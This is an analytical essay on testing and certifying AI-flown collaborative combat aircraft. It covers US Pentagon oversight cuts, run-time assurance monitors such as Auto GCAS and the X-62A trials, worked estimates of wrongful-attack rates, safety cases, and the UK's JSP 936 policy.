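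Hegseth has argued for speed since before the memorandum. In January he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). When he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said war was changing faster than "the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

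The argument has some force, because delay can cause harm. Suppose an older weapon would make 50 wrongful attacks in a year of war and its replacement would make 20. Another year of testing would then result in 30 more wrongful attacks, unless it uncovered a fault that would have caused more than that. In peacetime, though, the older weapon isn't attacking anyone, so another year of testing does much less harm.

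A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September gives an example of faster approval, though it covers only defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Reusing good test results is reasonable, but with software that learns from examples, finding out whether a change is material may take a fairly thorough test.

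The new directive was due by 3 September. It had not appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, and it seems not to have become public by early December. The 2023 version presumably still applies, but the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, so an unpublished change to the directive is possible.

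The same report contains a hint of what the administration wants. American and Russian diplomats had several demands removed from a draft of international rules in the last hours of talks in Geneva, which ended on 4 September. The draft had called for autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, and for a person to check targets chosen by AI. But the draft isn't binding, and a country may have reasons to reject an international rule that it follows at home.

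A Senate committee's defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses happen more often than accidents, so counting them reveals a high error rate sooner. But the full Senate hadn't taken up the bill by mid-November, and Congress will have to start again unless it passes a final version by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

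### The office that checks the tests

The armed services test their own weapons and have an interest in good results. The Pentagon therefore has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 makes the office responsible for the standards for testing autonomy and for directing retests after a weapon is changed.

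In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractors' work within seven days. The number had risen to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the change would make the forces more efficient.

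The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. Even with fewer programmes, the office's load rose from about two per civilian post to nearly four. It oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track process for fielding weapons. Staff told the auditors that they were covering weapons outside their own fields and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The lack of electronic warfare expertise is particularly bad for testing a CCA, because jamming and false radar signals are among the most likely ways to make its software fail.

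The auditors found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but they did not find a case in which this has happened. Such a case would be hard to find if fewer people are looking. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's request for 2027 would cut the office's budget by a further two-thirds, even though the Senate bill would give the office more to do.

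New organisations may take over some of the testing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to have the command working by October 2027. The Senate's version of such a command would have authority over its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would probably understand autonomy better than the shrunken office does, but they would work for the commander whose job is to get the weapons into service.

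Monitoring after release also looks uncertain. For another audit, published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, KJZZ reports. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would collect the recordings of false labels that could make up for the shortage of test flights.

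Outsiders can check less of this than before. The test office used to publish yearly reports on the faults it found in major weapons. By August 2026 it had put them, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that enemies could use AI to compile the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That is a real danger, but the restriction also means the public may not find out how a CCA did in its tests.

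## Safeguards in flight and the safety case

Trials alone can't show that a CCA's software makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 100,000 encounters. For some kinds of mistake, trials don't have to show this, because engineers can add a much simpler program that stops the aircraft from acting on the mistake. Most of the proof then has to cover only the simpler program.

### A simple program that overrules a complex one

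Engineers call this run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a system that works roughly like this:

1. A primary controller, which can be a learned program or a human pilot, proposes an action, such as a hard turn.
2. A monitor calculates whether the aircraft could still escape afterwards without crossing a limit.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
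4. If it couldn't, a backup controller replaces or adjusts the action.

The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be within every limit when it can no longer avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

Suppose a CCA flies straight at a border at 250 metres per second, and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn. The radius of the turn is

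*R = V² / (g × tan φ)*

where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. With a bank of 60 degrees the radius is about 3.7 kilometres, so the turn has to begin at least 15 seconds before the border.

The monitor needs no information about tactics, so engineers don't have to verify it again each time they change the tactical software. This helps an air force that wants to move six companies' programs between aircraft.

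Testing the mission software and the monitor separately also requires far less flying. Suppose the software would take the aircraft across a border once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft crosses once in a million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need three million clean flight hours to show this directly. Testing the two parts separately takes 300 hours and 30,000 simulated interventions, and a mathematical proof could replace many of the simulations.

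But the failures may not be independent. If a jammer shifts the aircraft's GPS position by ten kilometres, both programs may use the false position. The proof also applies only to the engineers' model of the aircraft. The YFQ-42A that crashed in April had the wrong weight and balance figures in its autopilot, and a monitor that used the same figures would have miscalculated the escape. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the primary controller but can't replace it.

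### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from a system that supervises human pilots. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

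Here the pilot is the primary controller. The monitor uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict a collision, and the backup controller can perform only one manoeuvre. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the automatic ground collision avoidance system with Lockheed Martin. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The 98 per cent figure is the developer's own estimate, so the count of rescues is better evidence.

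There seems to be no public count of unwanted activations, in which the system takes over from a pilot who didn't need help. They matter because a pilot may switch the system off if it keeps taking over during deliberate low flying. Colonel Hamilton, who worked on the system before he became known for his story about the rogue drone, said that pilots resisted it.

According to AFRL, Auto GCAS limits unwanted interruptions by waiting until the last instant to act. If a jet is descending at 150 metres per second, acting two seconds earlier would add 300 metres of margin, but it would also interrupt every deliberate dive that a pilot meant to end within those 300 metres. Waiting leaves less room for an error in the map or the GPS position.

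An unwanted activation of a safeguard could pull a CCA away from the fighter it is protecting, even though there is no pilot aboard to disturb. An enemy who learned where CCAs always turn back could wait just beyond that line.

### Limits a monitor can check in combat

A simple monitor can enforce a limit if engineers can express the limit as a number, the aircraft can reliably measure how close it is to that limit, and it can still do something safe when it gets close. Height limits and boundaries meet these conditions.

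*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of such limits in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. The team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and told the pilot to try to fly through both. They also limited acceleration and set a boundary on the map. The system passed all 14 tests over five flights, although it exceeded the acceleration limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command.

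Their monitor takes control gradually instead of all at once:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, with λ = e^(−βh)*

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began its escape now, and *β* determines how early the monitor acts. Suppose engineers measure *h* in seconds and set *β* to 0.5. With a margin of ten seconds, the escape command makes up less than 1 per cent of the mixture. With two seconds it makes up 37 per cent, and with none it makes up 100 per cent.

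A person flew the aircraft in all of these tests. The method doesn't depend on who proposes the action, so it should work for a learned program too, but the evidence for that is from a simulator. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a similar monitor supervised a neural network flying a simulated X-62A. The equations in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* leave out the wind. In the border example, a tailwind of 30 metres per second would carry the aircraft about 700 metres too far, so engineers have to add a margin.

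| Limit | Can a simple monitor check it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Yes | The map or the height reading is wrong |
| Boundary | Yes | The GPS position is false |
| Age of the order to attack | Yes, with a clock | The situation changes before the order expires |
| Weapon arming | Yes, with a lock that needs a valid order | The operator gave the order because of a wrong label |
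| Friendly aircraft in the line of fire | Partly | The monitor only has the positions of aircraft that report them |
| Whether a vehicle is military | No | |
| Whether an attack would harm too many civilians | No | |

A boundary has to contain the missile as well as the aircraft. Suppose the military closes a square of sea 300 kilometres wide, and the missile can fly 100 kilometres. A CCA could fire in any direction only from a central square 100 kilometres wide, which is a ninth of the area. Nearer the edge, the monitor would have to block shots that point outwards. Ukraine had no such safeguard in 2001, when its missile flew far past a target drone and hit an airliner.

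A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) can almost always hold fire, so its weapons are easier to limit than its flight. But holding fire puts the pilot it was supposed to protect at greater risk.

No instrument measures whether a vehicle is military. A militia and a farmer can drive the same model of pickup truck at the same speed. A second recognition program could check the first, but it would also be a learned program, so engineers couldn't verify it the way they can verify a simple monitor, and it might make the same mistakes.

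Engineers can give an uncrewed aircraft simple rules for recognizing civilian planes, such as never firing at one that broadcasts a civilian code. That rule would have saved Iran Air 655, but it wouldn't protect an airliner with a broken transponder, and an enemy could broadcast a civilian code to avoid attack.

### What the X-62A dogfights taught

The X-62A was also the first full-sized fighter flown by software trained by machine learning, in December 2022, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes those first flights. By September 2023 the software was flying the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

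The testers made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 per flight, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). They started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

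Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off, though they would have had little chance to notice a fault and react in 1.1 seconds. Kohler reports that they never had to switch it off during the dogfights, but they may have had to on the other flights.

Kohler also explains that machine learning had been barred from such uses because the risk was high and nobody had an independent means of control. The X-62A provided one with its safety pilots and a separate safety system that disengages the AI. According to AFRL, teams could change the software and fly again within hours without raising airworthiness problems. Officials can therefore approve the safeguards once and let engineers change the learned software inside them. Six F-16s in Florida now keep certification short in the same way, by running new autonomy software on top of unchanged core avionics with a pilot who can override it (Small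 Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026)).

Frank Kendall said the programme's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with CCAs, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). But a CCA has no safety pilot on board to react to a problem that nobody wrote a limit for.

The testers also checked whether the software obeyed training rules, stayed within weapons zones and kept a clear line of fire. In a programme update quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon said they did this "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning before anyone could prove such behaviour mathematically. Their evidence was therefore the software's good behaviour in trials. Even 21 perfect flights with unchanged software would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight.

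The dogfights tested how well the software could fly but not how well it could identify other aircraft, because it faced one known opponent. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that AI had flown the X-62A to evade a missile, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. An upgrade to the aircraft will let researchers test software with several kinds of live sensor (Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*). These tests could show more about how software labels what it detects.

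### A safety case for one patrol

Deciding whether an aircraft is ready requires combining the limits, the trials and the human checks into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author breaks that top claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

How much a safety analysis must cover depends on the aircraft's stated use. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation while a monitor keeps it inside a boundary and away from other aircraft. The analysis covers only planned manoeuvres inside the test range, and an operational aircraft would need a much broader one.

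Suppose CCAs patrol the closed square of sea, where they may attack only aircraft and an operator orders each attack. The top claim of the safety case could be that, with this version of the software, the CCAs and their operators make no more wrongful attacks than the crewed fighters they replace.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless aircraft rarely enter the area | The published closure, radar records of strays | An airliner flies around a storm |
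| The CCA and its missiles stay inside | Proof that the monitor works, flight tests, the missile's range | The enemy sends false GPS signals |
| The CCA can't fire without a recent order | A lock separate from the mission software, tests of every mode, including a lost link | The designers overlook a way round the lock |
| The software rarely labels a harmless aircraft hostile | Recordings from patrols, simulations | A war looks different from the recordings |
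| Operators reject most wrong labels | Trials with busy pilots who don't know which labels are wrong | They expect only enemies there |
| After a first error, people can stop the other CCAs | Drills, including some with jamming | Nobody learns of the error in time |

The last row addresses common-cause failure. Without it, a safety argument could hold for each aircraft separately but fail because of a fault shared by the whole fleet.

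The weakest safeguard is probably the identification of stray aircraft. Suppose a harmless aircraft strays into the area on one patrol in 200, the software mislabels one in 1,000 of these aircraft as hostile, and the operator accepts one in ten of the wrong labels. Together these rates give one wrongful attack in two million patrols, or about one every 37 years at 150 patrols a day.

But strays are almost by definition unusual aircraft. An aircraft may stray because its instruments have failed, and its transponder may be silent for the same reason. If the software mislabels one in 100 of them, and operators who believe the area is empty accept half of the wrong labels, there will be a wrongful attack every 40,000 patrols, or about every nine months. Closing the area makes a mistake less likely by keeping people out, but it also gives everybody a reason to assume, much as the crew of the Vincennes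 did, that whatever comes in is an enemy.

A friendly fighter flying home with a broken transponder may be in more danger than an airliner, since it has a reason to cross the area. More testing effort is therefore best spent on stray aircraft and friendly aircraft that are not transmitting, rather than on further proof that the CCA stays within its boundary.

### The same argument near civilians

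If the CCA attacks ground vehicles near a town, the monitor can still keep it inside a boundary, but civilians are inside that boundary too. The claim that harmless people rarely enter the area is then false.

Suppose the software examines 1,000 civilian vehicles on each sortie, with the more favourable of the two pairs of error rates above. On average, it would label one of them hostile, and the operator would accept that label one time in ten. This gives a wrongful attack every ten sorties instead of every two million patrols, although the error rates are the same. To reduce the rate of wrongful attacks to one in 1,000 sorties with the same operators, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate to one in 100,000.

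The safety case also needs new claims about harm to civilians near the target. Correctly identifying a tank doesn't protect the family sheltering behind it, so somebody has to estimate the blast and judge whether the military gain justifies the expected harm. People may also walk into the area after it was last observed. A monitor could enforce a minimum distance from a school only if the school is correctly mapped, and the main American database still listed the school in Minab as a military site.

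Someone writing the safety case honestly might conclude that the evidence can't support it, or that it supports only attacks on a few distinctive targets in places without traffic. Either conclusion is useful because it shows which permissions to withhold from an aircraft that may be perfectly suitable for patrol.

### Safe compared with what

A safety case also needs a standard for "acceptably safe", and the choice can decide the outcome.

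The most lenient standard is equivalence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, allows teams to argue that the risk from AI is "no greater than the system being replaced". Luckey's argument about smart and dumb weapons also supports this standard. An air force that already accepts the risk of crewed fighters would find it hard to object to an equally risky CCA.

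How strict this standard is depends on what the new weapon replaces. An autonomous weapon that replaces a minefield could pass while harming as many children as the mines did. The ministry's phrase "Globally At Least Equivalent" also suggests an overall comparison, which a CCA could pass by saving pilots while putting civilians at more risk. Simpson and Müller, the philosophers who oppose moving risk onto civilians, would want a separate comparison of the risk to civilians.

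Proving equivalence can also take many tests. If pilots and CCAs both attack the wrong target in 2 per cent of simulated encounters, each would need about 9,700 encounters for a four-in-five chance of showing that the CCA's error rate is at most half a percentage point higher. That is about four times as many as are needed to detect a drop from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

Others would want the new weapon to be clearly safer than the older one, to allow for faults the tests missed. An ally whose territory the aircraft cross might insist on this, and so might anyone who worries about a hidden fault shared by the whole fleet. The objection is that in wartime this standard would delay the new weapon while errors with the older one continue.

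An absolute safety standard doesn't compare the new aircraft with the older weapon. Sparrow's version is the most extreme, since he demands a perfect weapon and no aircraft could meet that standard. UNIDIR argues that teams of humans and machines can't prevent every accident by themselves, which supports people who would refuse such weapons altogether. Civil aviation instead uses a numerical standard. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours. If 150 CCAs each flew 300 hours a year, they would take about 22,000 years to fly a billion hours.

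British military aviation already combines a fixed limit on risk with a duty to reduce it further. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) keeps the existing rule that risk to life must be tolerable and "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". Under that rule, a team that could cheaply remove a danger has to do so, even if the old aircraft had the same danger. The notice covers aircraft safety, not the choice of targets, but the rule would make sense for wrongful attacks too. A CCA would then have to keep harm to civilians below a fixed limit, do no worse than the crewed fighter, and include any further safeguard whose cost is reasonable.

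### Releasing the aircraft in stages

A safety case written before an aircraft enters service relies on predictions, so it makes sense to grant permissions one at a time. The U.S. Air Force, for example, first flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles, then checked in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out operators' commands correctly, and only then fired a missile from it.

Permissions in service could follow the same pattern. CCAs might first label tracks on patrol without missiles, then carry locked missiles, then attack on orders inside a closed area. Before each stage, officials should write down which results would allow the next stage and which would return the aircraft to an earlier one, because people under pressure can explain away almost any result afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) links approval points in a project to documents such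 as safety case reports, where they apply.

Once the aircraft are in service, the monitor can provide early warnings. Suppose it intervened on two patrols in 1,000 before an update and on 12 in 1,000 after it, but no aircraft crossed a boundary. An air force that reported only accidents would miss that the mission software now needed correcting six times as often. The Military Aviation Authority tells teams to keep looking for "counter-evidence" to the claim that a system is safe, and the monitor's record is an obvious source.

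Someone outside the project also has to be able to reject the safety case. This is difficult because reviewers need to understand both safety engineering and data science. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that reviewers lack objective criteria, so two of them may judge the same case differently. Companies may also want to hide parts of a case to protect their designs. With several suppliers working on one CCA, a reviewer could easily receive a case that omits the most important parts.

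### The British model

JSP 936 requires most of these practices for everything from personnel software to weapons. Teams must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, show how it behaves outside them, and limit its behaviour by place, time or function. They must test an updated program's old abilities as well as its new ones, and monitor it in use. If severe harm is occurring, they must halt the system safely. They must not adopt AI for a purpose if the difficulty of assuring the system creates too much risk.

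Who gives approval depends on the level of risk. Minor and moderate risks can stay with one of the ministry's main organisations, major ones go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to a top official or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that helps to apply force gets special attention. Each main organisation must provide a yearly statement of ethical assurance, supported by evidence, and each has now appointed a senior officer responsible for this, according to UK Defence Journal.

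The UK Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval a weapon needs on the risk that remains if its safeguards work "as intended". A dangerous weapon whose monitor looks good on paper could therefore go to a lower level for approval, where fewer senior people would ask whether the monitor works. It would be safer to set the level by the harm the weapon could do if the monitor failed.

JSP 936 also leaves gaps in reporting and review. It has no incident-reporting scheme of its own, so it relies on the ministry's other procedures. It recommends but does not require independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects. Its cover note calls much of the policy an "aiming point", because many of the tools are still in development.

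The Pentagon has the beginnings of something similar. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that American defence teams collect evidence under explicit claims and keep it up to date after release. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's new software rules also require a record of the AI models, versions and important datasets developers used to generate or test a program. A reviewer could use this record to identify which parts of a safety case an update affects.

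How well JSP 936 works in practice is uncertain. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary, reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including what counts as adequate evidence. According to AI Knowledge Tree, the second part of the policy, which contains the toolkit for rating ethical risks, is not public. Outsiders can see which level of risk needs a minister's approval, but not how the ministry would decide that an aircraft had reached it.
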